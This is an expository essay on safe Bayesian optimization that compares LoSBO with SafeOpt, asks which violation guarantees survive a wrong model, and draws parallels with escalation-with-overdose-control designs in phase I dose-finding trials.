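LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which admitted setting to try. A wrong norm bound, kernel or length scale can therefore make the search slower but not unsafe, and the user can adjust β freely. This is probably why LoSBO performed better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. LoSBO chose its queries with β = 2, while SafeOpt needed much wider bounds to stay safe.

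The remedy replaces the assumed norm bound with an assumed Lipschitz bound, L. If the temperature can really change by 0.8 degrees per step, a setting 14 steps away could be 4.2 degrees too hot. Estimating L from trials doesn't solve this, because those trials would already have to be safe. If L is much too high, the method hardly moves from its seed, as happens when a norm bound is too high. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which users can't do because they don't know that function. Their main tests also started each run in the same safe region as the best setting, so the method never had to cross an unsafe region to reach it. LoSBO has not been proven to find the best reachable setting.

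Still, engineers often know something useful about L. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended the method to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a real self-driving car. Each query was one lap of a test track. The search improved on the initial controller, and the car never left the track or violated any other constraint. In simulation, the method performed about as well as the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt.

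Another approach still relies on the Gaussian process for safety but chooses its settings more carefully. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) learn the model from data instead of having an engineer design it by hand.

### Which tolerant guarantees survive a wrong model

Many tolerant methods depend on the same assumptions as SafeOpt. VABO and XsF take their risk estimates from the Gaussian process, and the bounds on total violation for CONFIG and RPOL hold only if the norm bound is valid.

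Zhou and Ji's guarantees also depend on the norm bound that the user sets for g, and their algorithm uses this bound to clip its estimate of g. If the user sets the bound to 1 and a setting actually exceeds the limit by 3, the algorithm raises the penalty weight as if the excess were at most 1.

Other limits hold no matter how bad the model is. They include a rule to stop after the tenth visible failure, SAFE-BOCP's limit on the violation rate if the readings are exact and the run is long enough, and F-GP-UCB's limit on crashes for a fixed zone size. All of these limit how often violations happen, not how large they are, so they suit a drill better than a compressor.

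A broken guarantee also does more harm in some applications than in others. If VABO exceeds its budget in 20% of runs instead of 10%, a machine that tolerates small excesses wears a little more. The same error in a strict method may kill someone, because users choose strict methods for machines on which a single violation is a disaster.

### Dose-finding trials in medicine

Early cancer trials show how a field can accept serious harm openly and set limits on it. A phase I trial gives a new drug to people for the first time, usually to find the maximum tolerated dose. This is the dose γ at which a chosen proportion θ of patients has a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a medically unacceptable side effect:

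P(dose-limiting toxicity | dose = γ) = θ

Trials aim for such a dose on the assumption that higher doses of these drugs are both more effective and more toxic, according to *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*. A trial that avoided all toxicity could settle on a dose too low to be effective.

The harm here is significant and sometimes irreversible. It is defensible mainly because the patients consent and have few alternatives. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* calls these trials one of very few options for patients whose advanced cancer no longer responds to available treatment. It cites a review of 460 trials from 1991 to 2002, in which 10.6% of the patients assessed for a response had one. Later patients benefit too, because subsequent trials use the chosen dose. The definition of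 the maximum tolerated dose also depends on how severe and reversible the side effects are, so the limit is based at least partly on the harm.

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced escalation with overdose control in 1998. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* explains that they wanted to expose fewer patients to toxic doses than an earlier model-based method did. Before the trial, doctors set a feasibility bound, the highest acceptable probability that a patient's dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose, γ. After each result, a Bayesian model updates its estimate of γ, and the next patient receives the dose at which this probability equals the bound.

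Suppose the bound is 25% and the model's estimate of γ is normal with a mean of 50 mg and a standard deviation of 10 mg. The next dose is then 43.3 mg. If more results reduce the standard deviation to 5 mg without changing the mean, the dose rises to 46.6 mg.

In Bayesian optimization terms, g is the toxicity risk at a dose minus θ, and a bound of 25% means a required feasibility probability of 75%. XsF's cautious mode requires 99%. A violation here is a dose whose toxicity risk exceeds θ, not a toxic reaction in one patient. If θ is one third and 30 patients all receive the maximum tolerated dose, about ten of them will have a dose-limiting toxicity even though nobody received an overdose.

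Dose-finding is easier than most problems in one respect, because toxicity rises with the dose. A trial of one drug can therefore start low and work upwards, with no unsafe doses lying between safe ones.

In *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017) note that some trials keep the feasibility bound fixed and others change it during the trial. Some methods that change the bound can recommend an incoherent escalation, which raises the dose straight after a toxic reaction. In the paper's example, a patient reacts badly to 43.3 mg, and the model lowers its mean to 48 mg and its standard deviation to 9.5 mg. If the bound rises to 35% at the same time, the next dose is 44.3 mg, higher than the dose that caused the reaction.

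XsF can have the same problem. If nine allowed failures and only 20 queries remain after a failure, XsF's formula lowers the required feasibility probability from 50% to about 40%. The search then takes more risk because of the unused budget, even though its last query failed.

Some newer trials guard against this by adding simple rules to the model. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a trial that combined the drugs M1774 and niraparib on different schedules. The trial allows a higher regimen only if the model's predicted probability that its toxicity exceeds 35% is below a cap, which the trial team chose by simulation. Three further rules apply whatever the model predicts. Each escalation may change only one drug or the schedule, the dose of M1774 may not more than double, and neither drug's dose may rise if anyone in the current group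 had a dose-limiting toxicity.

Trials outside cancer also use such rules. *A dose-finding design for dual-agent trials with patient-specific doses for one agent* describes an opiate detoxification trial in which doctors may not skip doses of the drug under study. After a toxic reaction, the next group may not receive a higher dose of it than the patient who had the reaction. An engineer could add similar rules to a tolerant search, such as limiting how far the set-points move per query and forbidding a bolder query straight after a violation. These rules need no norm bound, so they still apply when the model is wrong.
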